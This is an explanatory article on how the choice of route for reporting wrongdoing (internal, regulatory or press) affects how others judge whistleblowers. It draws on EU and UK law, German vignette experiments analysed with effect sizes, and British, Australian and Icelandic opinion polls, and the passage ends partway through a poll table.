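# Reporting inside, to a regulator or to the press: how the route affects judgments of whistleblowers

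## The three routes and what studies of them measure

A whistleblower is someone who discloses wrongdoing or danger in an organisation where they work or used to work. They can tell somebody inside the organisation, an official body with power over it, or the press. Psychologists and management scholars have studied how other people judge the whistleblower and whether they believe the claim, while lawyers have mostly asked whom the law should protect.

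A hypothetical engineer, Ruth, works at a company that makes home battery packs. Her test logs show that one model overheats when it charges in a warm room, and the company is still selling it. She could take the logs to the compliance department, the national product-safety authority or a newspaper. The danger and the strength of her evidence are the same whichever she chooses.

If Ruth tells compliance, her manager or the board, she makes an internal report. If she writes to the authority, she makes a regulatory report, which is a disclosure to an official body that can investigate or act. If she gives the logs to a journalist or posts them online, she makes a press disclosure. If she goes to compliance first and writes to the authority or the newspaper only after that fails, she has followed an internal-first sequence.

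### Whether an internal report counts as whistleblowing

Scholars disagree about whether Ruth's first option, reporting inside the organization, counts as whistleblowing. Most researchers start from Near and Miceli's 1985 definition, which describes whistleblowing as the disclosure of "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" by current or former members of an organization to someone who may be able to act on the disclosure. Fischer and Gollwitzer adopt this definition in *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (2023) because it is broad. It covers Ruth's report to the compliance office, but not a complaint to a friend.

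Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, defined the term much more narrowly, as a dissenting act of public accusation that requires disloyalty to the organisation and a free choice to disclose to an outside party. The whistleblower's motive plays no part in this definition. It depends instead on a conflict of loyalties, which Jubb framed in terms of confidentiality and the organisation's rights over its information. Ruth's visit to compliance keeps the information inside the organisation, so on his account she is not yet a whistleblower. The US Supreme Court reached a similar result for one statute, the Dodd-Frank Act. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, it held that employees who report securities violations only inside their firm are not whistleblowers under the Act, so its protection against retaliation does not cover them.

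A comparison of routes needs the broad definition, because Jubb's narrower one excludes internal reporting. His definition is still a useful reminder that survey respondents who hear "whistleblower" may picture someone talking to a newspaper. In that case, their answers are weak evidence of how they would judge a colleague who went to compliance.

Sources also define "external" differently. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general whistleblower law, defines external reporting as reporting to a competent authority. In the Parliament of Australia's *Internal, regulatory, and external reporting channels*, a committee used "external" only for the media, campaign groups and unions, and put regulators in a separate tier. Fischer and Gollwitzer, in *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, give the media as their example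 of an external channel. A finding about "external" whistleblowers may therefore concern Ruth's letter to the authority in one article and her call to a reporter in another. The terms "regulatory report" and "press disclosure" distinguish the two.

### Four judgments of one person

If Ruth's colleagues learn what she did, they may judge her moral character, meaning her honesty, fairness and principles. They will also have some view of her claim's credibility, meaning how likely it is that the battery overheats. Two further judgments are whether the company should be free to sack her (support for protecting her) and whether they want her on their own team.

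Someone can judge a whistleblower favorably in one of these four ways and unfavorably in another, so a study that measures only one judgment does not show the others. One colleague thinks Ruth is honest but has misread the logs. Another thinks the logs are right but that she is settling a score over a missed promotion. A third would sign a petition against her dismissal but would rather not share an office with her, in case she reports him next.

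Observers cannot see why Ruth acted, so they infer a reason, which psychologists call motive attribution. They may base it partly on the route she chose. Someone who thinks she called the newspaper because she wanted fame may think less of her character, but need not find her claim less believable, because an engineer's test logs can be good evidence even if she is vain.

Legal protection is a separate question from all four, and the law could protect Ruth even if she were unpopular. Under the preamble to the European Union's Directive, the motives of the person reporting are irrelevant to protection. Ruth needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true when she reports it, but she keeps the protection if she makes an honest mistake about the battery. British law has moved in the same direction. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* originally required "good faith" from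 a worker who reported outside the employer and the official bodies, but Parliament dropped that condition in 2013.

### What each kind of study can show

A vignette experiment isolates the effect of the route better than other methods do. One based on Ruth's case might recruit 600 people and randomly assign each to read one of three short stories, identical except for who receives the logs. If readers of the newspaper version rate her character lower than readers of the compliance version do, by more than chance would produce, the difference is due to the recipient.

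However, the story leaves out much of a real situation, since the reader has no job at risk and has never met Ruth. If the story states as a fact that the battery overheats, the experiment can measure what readers think of Ruth but not whether they would have believed her. An experiment can measure credibility only if the story leaves it uncertain whether the battery overheats.

People's responses to a story can also differ from their behavior. Fischer and Gollwitzer compared four ways of studying the decision to report. In scenario studies, where participants say what they would do, more than 60% chose to report. The rate fell below 40% in staged laboratory situations and in games played for money. In one of the staged studies, by Bocchiaro and colleagues in 2012, an experimenter asked students to recommend a supposedly traumatic study to their friends as "exciting". Students could complain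 to an ethics committee through a box on the wall, but fewer than one in ten did. Fischer and Gollwitzer call their comparison imperfect evidence, and it rests on only two studies per method. It also concerns people deciding whether to report, whereas the experiments on routes ask people to judge somebody else. But the likely cause, that people can give a flattering answer on a questionnaire without having to act on it, applies to judging as well.

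This matters because the field relies mostly on questionnaires. According to IZA World of Labor, a digest of research in labour economics, about 60% of empirical studies of internal whistleblowing are surveys of intentions in hypothetical scenarios, and about 20% are experiments in which decisions have real consequences.

Surveys can also ask about real events. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe one in which Dungan and colleagues (2019) asked US government employees whether they had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity and whom they had told, with a list running from the immediate supervisor to the news media. Such a survey covers real workplaces and real retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm done to a person for reporting). But the employees chose their own routes, and those who went to the press may have had graver cases, worse employers or an earlier internal report that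 failed. If they also suffered more retaliation, researchers cannot tell from the survey alone whether the route was the cause. Respondents' memories and their wish to look good also add some error.

A case file contains the documents from one episode, such as the memo, the complaint, the court papers and the press coverage. It can show the order of events, which a short story leaves out and a questionnaire simplifies. For instance, it can show that a company attacked a whistleblower's motives only after the press coverage appeared. But one case cannot show what would have happened if the whistleblower had taken another route. Well-documented cases are also more often ones that became public, because an internal report that worked usually leaves nothing for an outsider to read.

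Experiments usually report their results as an effect size. The common one, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within the groups:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

In an invented example, readers rate Ruth's character at 5.4 out of 7 when she goes to compliance and 4.8 when she goes to the newspaper, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The difference of 0.6 is half a standard deviation, so *d* is 0.5, midway between the conventional marks for a small effect (0.2) and a large one (0.8). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the compliance story would rate Ruth higher than a randomly chosen reader of the newspaper story about 64% of the time. The figure would be 50% with no effect and about 71% at *d* = 0.8, so the two groups' ratings overlap a lot even when the effect is large.

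An effect size also doesn't show where the averages lie on the scale. A whistleblower can be rated lower than an internal reporter without being rated badly. In the invented example, both averages are above the midpoint, so readers think well of Ruth whichever route she takes.

### How the law ranks the routes

Whistleblower laws explicitly rank the routes by attaching more conditions to protection the further the information goes from the employer. The 1998 act inserted the British rules into the *Employment Rights Act 1996*.

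| Route | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and within the Directive's scope | Reasonable belief that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed wrong or danger |
| Regulatory report | The same conditions; no earlier internal report needed | Also a reasonable belief that the allegation is substantially true and within the body's remit; no earlier internal report needed |
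| Press disclosure | Also one of the conditions in Article 15 | Also a reasonable belief in substantial truth, no purpose of personal gain, reasonableness in all the circumstances, and one of several further conditions |

Neither system makes Ruth go to compliance before she goes to the authority. Section 43F of the act, which covers reports to official bodies, doesn't require an internal report first, although IZA World of Labor lists the UK among the countries that do. The European Union's Directive lets people report directly to an authority, but it also tells member states to encourage internal reports where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation.

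The ranking bites at the newspaper. Article 15, under the heading *Public Disclosures*, protects a person who goes public in any of these situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report before it, and no appropriate action followed in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
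- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is itself involved.

The article steps aside where a country has its own system of protection for people who go directly to the press.

Under the first condition, Ruth must still report to the authority if compliance does nothing. Compliance has up to three months from acknowledging her report to give her feedback, and the authority then has another three months, or six in duly justified cases. The second condition may let her avoid the wait, since a battery that could start a fire looks like a manifest danger, but she would be relying on a court to agree.

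British law is looser here. A whistleblower can go to the press if she has already reported substantially the same information to her employer, even if she hasn't told an official body. She can also do so if she reasonably believes that the employer will punish her for reporting to it or to an official body, or, where no official body covers the matter, that evidence is likely to disappear once the employer knows. In each case she must also show that going to the press was reasonable. A tribunal considers whom she told, how serious the failure was, whether it was continuing, and what the employer did or could have done about her first report. If the failure is of an "exceptionally serious nature", she doesn't need the earlier report or either belief, but she must still act reasonably and not for personal gain.

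The two systems also differ over conduct that breaks no rule. The Directive covers acts that are unlawful, or that defeat the purpose of EU rules, in listed areas such as product safety. The British list includes danger to any individual's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. If no standard covered charging in a warm room, Ruth would have a stronger claim to protection in Britain.

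### The case for reporting inside first, and against it

The main argument for reporting inside first is speed. According to the preamble to the European Union's Directive, information should quickly reach the people closest to the problem who can investigate and remedy it. Ruth's company can stop shipments this afternoon, while an authority has to open a file first.

The other main reason is that employees sometimes misjudge what they have seen. An IZA World of Labor article lists mistaken reports among the drawbacks of whistleblowing. If a faulty sensor produced Ruth's readings, a colleague in the test lab may find out within a day, and nobody outside the company need hear of it. A newspaper story could damage sales and reputations before anyone checks the sensor. The same article adds that internal reports spare firms fines, lawsuits and falls in the share price. This part of the argument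 is weaker, because those benefits go to the employer, and buyers of the battery gain only if the company fixes it.

Some arguments for the ranking are only arguments against going to the press. The Law Council of Australia told the Australian parliamentary committee that the media have no obligation to protect a source's identity and no duty to verify a claim before publishing it. Another submission pointed out that the media have no legal powers to investigate and that coverage could prejudice an inquiry already under way. Ruth could avoid most of these problems by going to a regulator, so they don't give her a reason to start with compliance.

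The chief objection to internal-first reporting is that it warns the accused. The manager who approved the battery may also control the server that holds the test logs. A. J. Brown, a professor who gave evidence to the same committee, favoured the three tiers but wanted people to be free to skip the internal one where the organisation was likely to destroy evidence or victimise others. The Directive's preamble also lists cartels, and cases where the person ultimately responsible is involved in the breach, as matters better taken to an authority. A related objection is delay, since the battery could stay on sale during the three months spent waiting for feedback.

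KPMG, the accounting firm, told the committee that companies would act faster on internal reports if they knew that wider disclosure could follow. On that view, the right to report outside helps internal channels work, and a strict duty to report inside first, with no option to go outside later, would remove the pressure on companies to act. The argument is plausible, but KPMG did not present it as a measured result.

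The European Court of Human Rights prefers internal reporting but allows exceptions. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), about an employee who had passed confidential documents to the media, its Grand Chamber held that the internal channel is in principle the best way to reconcile loyalty to an employer with the public interest. Lexploria's summary of the judgment describes going public as a last resort. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that this order is not absolute, since internal mechanisms have to exist and function. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Victory for whistleblowers* adds that the court accepted disclosure to the media where the conduct was part of the employer's normal business and was not illegal. A compliance department checks conduct against rules, so it may have nothing to correct when the conduct is lawful and management has chosen it.

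## The German experiments comparing all three routes

Legislators and judges rank the routes by weighing an employer's interests against the public's, whereas colleagues who hear about a disclosure judge the person who made it. *Qualitative data, Study 1* (Brotzeller, Van Houwelingen and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies of colleagues' judgments. Each study uses a single story to compare an internal report, a regulatory report, a press disclosure and silence.

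The researchers explain the effect mainly by the motives observers attribute to whistleblowers. An employee who tells the compliance department seems to want the problem fixed, while one who calls a newspaper might also want to hurt the employer. If observers judge character by the motive they infer, the route will change their rating of the whistleblower's character even when the wrongdoing is the same.

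### The motives people infer

Study 1 identified the motives people think of. The researchers recruited 201 adults through university mailing lists and gave them a story about an insurance company whose employees misled customers about the risks and benefits of its products. Another employee, Stephan (Stephanie in some versions), found out. Depending on the version, he kept it to himself or told the compliance department, Germany's financial regulator or a national daily newspaper. Participants then explained in their own words why he had acted as he did and what he wanted to achieve.

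Two coders who did not know the research question sorted the answers. They began with three categories from earlier research on how people explain forgiveness and punishment, and added new ones for answers that did not fit. Four motives came up often:

- **Helping others** ("prosocial"), for example by protecting customers from further harm: 52% of answers.
- **Self-interest** ("individualistic"), such as gaining an advantage or a better reputation: 36%.
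- **Doing the right thing** ("deontic"), meaning that he acted because morality required it, whatever the consequences: 31%.
- **Harming others** ("competitive"), for example by punishing colleagues or damaging the company: 12%.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one answer could contain several motives. The coders agreed well on all four motives, with kappa scores from 0.76 to 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

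When readers explained in their own words why Stephan reported, they mentioned helping others most often, then doing the right thing, then self-interest, then a wish to cause harm. This order was the same for every route, including the newspaper. They mostly attributed his silence, when he didn't report, to self-interest, and nobody mentioned doing the right thing.

### The hospital story

For Studies 2 and 3, the researchers wrote a new story, turned the four motives into a questionnaire and added a scale for judgments of character, which Study 1 had not measured. Readers imagined being physicians in a hospital where a member of their team, Dr Schmitt, had billed a health insurer for more services than patients had received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, learned about it. In the four versions, Dr Bauer told nobody, told the hospital's compliance department, told the responsible authorities or told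 a national newspaper.

Readers rated twelve statements about Dr Bauer's motives, three for each motive. They also rated sixteen statements about character, such as "Dr Bauer is honest". Both scales ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), so the midpoint was 3.5.

Study 2 was a small trial with 125 readers recruited through a university mailing list and the website of a popular psychology magazine. Study 3 had 742 readers from an online research panel. The researchers preregistered Study 3, publishing their hypotheses and their rule for ending data collection beforehand so that they could not choose a prediction to fit the results. They expected compliance to be rated best of the three routes and the newspaper worst. They registered two opposite predictions about silence, because readers might admire Dr Bauer for speaking up or resent it.

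| What Dr Bauer did | Study 2: average rating (standard deviation) | Study 3: average rating (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Told compliance | 4.34 (0.75) | 4.07 (0.66) |
| Told the authorities | 4.05 (0.92) | 3.87 (0.80) |
| Told a newspaper | 3.38 (1.12) | 2.83 (1.01) |
| Told nobody | 2.70 (0.84) | 2.64 (0.85) |

The order is the same in both studies and matches the predictions about the routes. The averages for compliance and the authorities are above the midpoint, so readers thought fairly well of Dr Bauer in those versions. The newspaper average is below the midpoint, and well below it in Study 3, where readers tended to disagree with statements such as "Dr Bauer is honest" even though Dr Bauer had exposed a fraud.

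Readers also disagreed most about Dr Bauer in the newspaper version, which has the largest standard deviation in both studies. Some gave ratings well above 2.83.

### Where the large drop comes

An effect size puts these gaps on a common scale. The typical spread for a pair of versions comes from squaring the two standard deviations, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This treats the two groups of readers as equal in size. For Study 3 the steps are:

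Compliance against the authorities:

- difference: 4.07 − 3.87 = 0.20
- typical spread: √((0.66² + 0.80²) / 2) = √0.538 = 0.73
- *d* = 0.20 / 0.73 = 0.27

The authorities against the newspaper:

- difference: 3.87 − 2.83 = 1.04
- typical spread: √((0.80² + 1.01²) / 2) = √0.830 = 0.91
- *d* = 1.04 / 0.91 = 1.14

The newspaper against silence:

- difference: 2.83 − 2.64 = 0.19
- typical spread: √((1.01² + 0.85²) / 2) = √0.871 = 0.93
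- *d* = 0.19 / 0.93 = 0.20

By the usual conventions, the first gap is small, the second is very large and the third is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the compliance version would rate Dr Bauer higher than a random reader of the authorities version would about 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The figure for the authorities version over the newspaper version is about 79%. Going outside the hospital lowered Dr Bauer's ratings only slightly when the report went to an official body, but much more when it went to a newspaper.

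Brotzeller and colleagues compared reporting to compliance with reporting to the authorities or the newspaper, taken together, and found that internal whistleblowers scored 0.72 points higher. That figure is the average of a 0.20-point lead over whistleblowers who went to the authorities and a 1.24-point lead over those who went to the newspaper. Someone who reads only the paper's statement that internal whistleblowers fare better than "external/public" ones could wrongly conclude that writing to a regulator damages a person's reputation about as much as calling a journalist.

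The gap between reporting to compliance and reporting to the authorities is small but probably real. If each version had about 185 readers, a quarter of the total, the gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce. The gap also appeared in Study 2, where *d* was about 0.35.

The researchers pooled the routes again when they compared reporting with silence. In Study 3, reporting raised the character rating by an average of 0.95 points. This fits a finding by Zachariah Berry, Ike Silver and Alex Shaw, reported in Kellogg Insight's *Are Whistleblowers Seen as Heroes or Snitches?* (2024), that employees who turn in coworkers for immoral acts look more moral and like better leaders. In the hospital story, though, the benefit depended heavily on the route. Compared with silence, telling compliance added 1.43 points, telling the authorities 1.23 and telling the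 newspaper 0.19. With 185 readers per version, a gap of 0.19 is at the edge of what chance could produce.

The newspaper source fared better in Study 2. Its rating was lower than the rating for going to the authorities by a *d* of about 0.65, and higher than the rating for silence by about 0.69. But Study 2 had only about 31 readers per version, so each figure could be off by roughly 0.5 in either direction. Study 3 had six times as many readers and deserves more weight. Together, the two studies give good evidence that going to the press lowers the rating a lot, and much weaker evidence that it lowers it almost to the level of silence.

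### How much the inferred motives explain

The researchers ran a mediation analysis on Study 3 to find out whether motives account for the gaps. This method estimates how much of the route's total effect on the character rating passes through the inferred motives.

The calculation multiplies two links. Take the motive of doing the right thing, and compare the newspaper with the authorities. Readers of the newspaper version rated that motive about 1.36 points lower. Among readers with the same version of the story and the same answers on the other motives, each extra point for doing the right thing went with 0.32 more points of character. Multiplying 1.36 by 0.32 gives 0.44, so this motive accounts for 0.44 of the 1.04 points that Dr Bauer lost by going to the newspaper. The same calculation for each motive divides up the whole gap:

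| Inferred motive | Share of the 1.04-point gap |
|---|---|
| Doing the right thing | 0.44 |
| Harming others | 0.22 |
| Helping others | 0.10 |
| Self-interest | 0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Not explained by the four motives | 0.26 |

The motives readers attributed to the whistleblower account for about three quarters of the gap. The largest part comes from readers giving the press source less credit for acting on principle, and suspicion of malice contributes about half as much. That fits Study 1, where only 12% of answers mentioned harm. Readers of the newspaper version rated harm higher when asked about it, but many may not have thought of it unprompted.

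Readers who saw Dr Bauer as self-interested gave clearly lower character ratings (a correlation of −0.51), but they also tended to see an intention to harm and to doubt that Dr Bauer wanted to do the right thing. Once the analysis accounts for those two motives, perceived self-interest doesn't help predict the ratings. On this reading, a colleague who decides that Ruth wanted to be famous thinks less of her mainly because he also stops believing that she acted on principle.

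It is less clear whether the motives explain the small gap between compliance and the authorities. Like the main test, the mediation analysis grouped the authorities with the newspaper as external routes, so its results for "internal against external" also mostly reflect the newspaper.

### Why the analysis cannot show that motives cause the ratings

The researchers assigned each reader a route at random, so they can say that the route changed both the inferred motives and the character ratings. The link from motive to character is a correlation between two sets of answers from the same readers, because the researchers did not assign beliefs about Dr Bauer's motives. Brotzeller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw causal conclusions from it.

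The dislike could also come before the suspicion. A physician who reads that Dr Bauer went to a newspaper might find this disloyal and take a dislike to him, then rate him as less honest and agree that he wanted to harm others. The data would look the same either way. Brotzeller and colleagues raise the related possibility that people who knew of the same wrongdoing and kept quiet feel reproached by the whistleblower's action, and protect themselves by thinking badly of the whistleblower's motives. Readers of the hospital story are in that position, since they know about the overbilling too. This can't be the whole explanation, because a colleague who tells compliance reproaches them just as much and still received the best ratings.

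The analysis may also overstate how much motives explain character, because readers may have been answering nearly the same question twice. "Wanted to do the right thing" and "is honest" are similar statements to rate about a stranger described in a few sentences, and the two scales had a correlation of 0.78 in Study 3. The researchers raised the same concern about the equally strong correlation in Study 2, and they expect a weaker link in real cases, where colleagues know more about the whistleblower.

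A better test would assign the motive as well. *Stakeholders' Attributions of Whistleblowers* (2022) reports an experiment that varied whether the whistleblower had selfish or altruistic motives and whether he or she had taken part in the wrongdoing. Fraternity and sorority members liked the altruistic whistleblower more than the selfish one and considered the altruist more legitimate. So the motive can change what people think of a whistleblower, as Brotzeller and colleagues suppose. But the experiment did not vary the route, so it does not show that suspicion about motives is what hurts people who go to the press.

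Brotzeller and colleagues suggest varying both reputation and route in one experiment. Readers would first learn that Dr Bauer is known as a caring person, or as a selfish one, and then find out whom he told. If the route affects judgments through the motives readers infer, going to the newspaper should lower their opinion of the caring Dr Bauer much less. If it lowered their opinion just as much, they would have to be objecting to the press disclosure itself.

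### Limits of the hospital story

The overbilling story suits an internal report unusually well, because one physician cheated an insurer and nothing suggests that the hospital approved. Readers of the compliance version also learned that the department's job is to make sure the hospital obeys the law. Going straight to a national newspaper about one colleague's invoices can look disproportionate, whatever the motive. If management had ordered the overbilling, or if patients had been in danger, readers might have seen the newspaper as a reasonable choice. Studies 2 and 3 used the same story, so the second result confirms the first only for this kind of case.

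Dr Bauer also never reports to compliance before calling the newspaper. Real whistleblowers usually report inside first, as the researchers point out. If Dr Bauer had done so, participants might have inferred a different motive and given a different rating. Part of the penalty in the hospital story could be for skipping internal reporting.

Participants took the viewpoint of a coworker in a hospital whose reputation a newspaper story could damage. This makes their judgments useful for learning how Ruth's colleagues might see her, but less so for the public, who have nothing to lose from bad publicity about her company. Brotzeller and colleagues cite an experiment by Pacilli and colleagues (2022) in which people judged a whistleblower more harshly if the whistleblower belonged to their own group. Newspaper readers with no tie to the hospital might therefore think better of Dr Bauer than his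 colleagues do, but the three studies did not include such readers.

The participants were volunteers, and many came from places that attract people with an interest in psychology. In Study 3, their average age was 49 and 64% were women. The gender balance probably matters little, because the researchers found no difference between the character ratings given by men and women. Nationality may matter more, because the studies were run in Germany with German institutions in the stories. People in a country with weaker regulators or a more trusted press could rank the routes differently.

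Study 3 has a further problem with its manipulation checks. To confirm that readers had taken in the difference between the versions, the researchers asked how likely the compliance department, the authorities and the newspaper each were to take action. The answers came out as expected in Study 2, but only one of the three did in Study 3. The researchers attribute this to a change of wording that made the questions harder to understand, and they went ahead with their planned analysis.

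This is a weakness, but it explains the main result poorly. Readers who missed whom Dr Bauer had told would have made the four averages more alike, yet the newspaper average is more than a point below the authorities' average. The researchers had also excluded people who failed questions about attention and comprehension. The failed checks leave it unclear what readers expected to happen next. Some may have assumed that a newspaper story would bring in the authorities anyway, and others that it would only embarrass the hospital.

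The character scale covers only one of the four judgments that colleagues make. The story presents the overbilling as a fact, and the researchers did not measure whether participants believed the claim. They asked about ostracism, psychological safety and intentions to quit, but the article does not report the answers by route.

### Whether the route reveals character

Readers treated the choice of route as a clue to what kind of person Dr Bauer was. A personality study by Fischer and Gollwitzer, who also worked on the German experiments, provides a way to check how good a clue it is. In that study, 724 people recruited online completed a questionnaire measuring six broad traits. A week later they imagined being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was cutting costs and discharging patients too early. They decided whether to disclose this and, if so, whether to report it inside or outside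 the organisation.

The researchers had predicted that agreeable people, who are forgiving and tolerant, would prefer to report inside, but they found no sign of this. The six traits together explained only 4% of the variation in the choice between reporting inside and outside.

Honesty-Humility, a tendency to be fair and genuine even when one could exploit others safely, was the one trait that stood out. People who scored higher on it were more likely to report inside, and each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of doing so by 1.57. If 75 out of 100 people with a certain score would report inside, about 82 out of 100 otherwise similar people who scored one point higher would. The finding passed the researchers' strict threshold for significance, but the analysis was exploratory rather than preregistered, so it needs repeating.

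If this finding holds, the readers of the hospital story were right about the direction, but they seem to have greatly overestimated how much the choice of route reveals about personality. In Study 3, the version of the story explained 36% of the variation in character ratings. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because they come from different kinds of analysis and the 36% includes the contrast with silence. Even so, the choice had a large effect on how people judged personality, although personality barely predicts it.

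This check is limited because Fischer and Gollwitzer offered a single outside option, with the media and the authorities as examples. Their results cannot show whether people who would choose a newspaper differ from people who would choose a regulator, and the German ratings fell most steeply between those two routes. Participants also said only what they would do, with no job at stake.

A report to compliance does not prove good character, even though it earned Dr Bauer the highest ratings. Sebastian Oelrich and Anne Chwolka found that the "Dark Triad" traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy can make internal whistleblowing more likely, according to Aarhus University's *Who blows the whistle on fraud?*.

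People may also report outside the organization because of the wrongdoing itself. In Fischer and Gollwitzer's data, those who judged the hospital's practice to be more wrong were slightly more likely to choose the outside route. The correlation was only 0.08, too weak to rely on, but it doesn't fit the idea that people who report outside act out of self-interest.

The employer probably also affects which route people choose. In Dungan and colleagues' survey of US government employees, whether people reported inside or outside was linked to how fair they thought the organisation was and how well it taught them about ways to report and whistleblowers' rights (Chicago Booth, *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*). If Ruth's company had never told its engineers that the compliance department takes safety reports, she might go to a newspaper for that reason alone, and her colleagues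 might still attribute her choice to her character.

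## Surveys of employees and the public on where to report wrongdoing

The German researchers inferred what people think of each route from their ratings of a fictional doctor, while survey researchers have asked people directly. The results seem to conflict on press disclosures. Readers of the hospital story rated the character of the doctor who called a newspaper below the midpoint, yet almost nine in ten adults in national polls say that insiders should be able to use the media.

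### What employees say

An early survey of employees produced the same ranking as the experiments. *Employee attitudes toward whistleblowing* (Collins and Callahan, 1992) reported that employees thought the most proper place to take a concern was inside the organisation, followed by law enforcement agencies and then the news media. The survey was mainly about legal protection for whistleblowers, which employees supported very strongly. Managers and supervisors supported it too.

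A ranking does not show how far apart the routes are. Employees would produce the same order whether they saw two equal steps from the boss to the police to a newspaper, or thought calling the police almost as proper as telling the boss and calling a newspaper outrageous. In the German data, the first step was small and the second very large. The 1992 order fits that pattern but can't confirm it. Reporting to "law enforcement" is also a narrower category than reporting to a regulator. Someone who would hesitate to bring the police into a workplace might be happy for Ruth to write to the product-safety authority about her battery.

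Collins and Callahan also found less support for protecting people who report unethical conduct than those who report illegal conduct. If no safety standard covers charging the battery in a warm room, some of Ruth's colleagues may be less willing to defend her job, even though the danger is the same.

Later workplace surveys are much larger but mostly address other questions. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) reports on a 2017–2018 survey of 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. About 41% had seen wrongdoing, and roughly seven in ten of those had raised a concern. The analysis concentrates on these reporters and on the managers who dealt with such cases, so it is better evidence on how organisations respond than on which route colleagues approve of. The researchers warn that their sample was probably unrepresentative, because most of the organisations already had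 a strong interest in handling reports well.

In a poll for the University of Greenwich, the polling company ComRes interviewed 2,000 British adults online between 26 and 28 October 2012 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Of the 1,114 who belonged to an organisation, most of them as employees, three quarters agreed that they would feel personally obliged to report wrongdoing to someone in the organisation. Only 58% were confident that the organisation would then respond appropriately, and 46% thought that management was serious about protecting people who report. Only 13% disagreed with the statement about protection, and the other 41% took no side or didn't know.

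Many people, then, feel a duty to report inside without much faith that it will work. The gap was even wider in Iceland, according to *Submission to the South Australian Independent Commission against Corruption* (2014) by the Australian non-profit Blueprint for Free Speech, which compared answers to the same questions across countries. In Iceland, 95% felt obliged to report, 57% were confident of a proper response and 38% thought management was serious about protecting people who report. But the pollsters did not ask whether people would feel equally obliged to tell a regulator or a newspaper, so the answers show that employees endorse internal reporting but not whether they prefer it.

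### When the public would allow a press disclosure

Researchers at Griffith, Melbourne and Greenwich universities wrote the questions with the pollsters, so the results are easy to compare across countries. Newspoll put them to 1,211 Australians in May 2012, five months before the British poll. The University of Iceland ran the Icelandic poll.

The British respondents first read a definition. Serious wrongdoing meant conduct that is "unlawful, unjust, dangerous or dishonest enough" to harm individuals, the organisation or society. Later they chose when an insider who knows about such wrongdoing should be able to turn to a journalist, the media or the internet:

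| Insiders should be able to use the media | Britain | Australia | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a first option, in any situation | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Whenever there are specific reasons to | 34% | 34% | 27% |
| Only as a last resort, if all else fails | 44% | 46% | 54% |
| Never | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Don't know | 8% | 8% | 6% |

The University of Greenwich added up the first three rows and announced that 88% of Britons would let whistleblowers use the media. That is accurate, but half of them would require the whistleblower to exhaust every other route first. A Sydney Morning Herald report on the Australian poll, reprinted in Whistleblowers Australia's *The Whistle* (2012), was more careful. It led with the 87% who accept media use, then added that most people wanted whistleblowers to try official channels first.

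The second row is hard to interpret because the pollsters did not define "specific reasons". One respondent may have been thinking of an immediate danger to life, and another of a manager who shreds documents. A third may have been thinking of an internal report that went nowhere, and would then hardly differ from someone who chose "last resort". At least 44% of the British respondents therefore insist on reporting internally first, or something like it, and the true share may be well above half.

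The pollsters also asked which way of reporting was most effective at stopping serious wrongdoing. In Britain 51% chose people in authority "via the official channels", 19% chose journalists or news organisations, 7% chose the internet, and 12% thought nothing worked. Only 26% therefore consider the press or the internet the most effective route, while 88% would allow its use. This means at least 62% of British adults would allow a press disclosure without thinking it the most effective route, and they seem to value it as a fallback.

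The answer chosen by 51% covers reporting to a regulator as well as internal reporting, since both reach people in authority through an official channel. Ruth would be following this advice whether she went to compliance or to the product-safety authority. Blueprint for Free Speech listed the answer as "internal channels", but the 51% can't be used to tell support for internal reporting from support for going to a regulator, only to distinguish both from going to the press.

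Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the Greenwich research, argued from the results that people will support those who go to the media unless organisations make it safer to speak up inside. The published answers are consistent with this but do not test it. A test would check whether people who don't trust their own management are more willing than those who do to accept an insider going to a journalist early. The Icelandic results don't support the idea. Icelanders had less faith in official channels than the British (47% called them the most effective route, and 18% said that nothing worked), yet fewer of them would accept an insider going to the media other than as a last resort.

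Respondents were more supportive of whistleblowing than they thought their society was. In Britain, 81% said that people should be supported for revealing serious wrongdoing, even if they give away inside information, and 6% wanted them punished. Only 47% thought that British society generally found such disclosures acceptable. In Australia, 81% also favoured support, while HR Career's *Australia not an 'anti-dobbing' culture* reports that 53% thought society accepted whistleblowing.

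The Greenwich researchers take this to mean that the public is friendlier to whistleblowers than people realise. Another explanation is that respondents, as in the scenario studies, risk nothing by giving an answer that reflects well on them, and may describe their neighbours more frankly. The polls don't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

### Why people can back the right and dislike the person who uses it

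The polls and the hospital story conflict much less when Dr Bauer's conduct is compared with the answers in the table. Only 10% of Britons would accept going straight to a newspaper whatever the situation. Another 34% would want specific reasons, and would find few in one physician's overbilling. A further 49% would treat the press as a last resort or rule it out entirely. People with these opinions could easily rate Dr Bauer poorly.

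The stakes differ too. Poll respondents were asked about "serious wrongdoing" in the abstract and may well have thought of a famous scandal in which people died. The German participants judged only the overbilling.

Closeness also matters, and here the polls contain some evidence of their own. Respondents rated how acceptable it was to reveal inside information about three kinds of wrongdoer:

| Acceptable to reveal serious wrongdoing by | Britain | Australia |
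|---|---|---|
| People in charge | 71% | 82% |
| Other staff | 70% | 77% |
| A family member or friend in the organisation | 58% | 60% |

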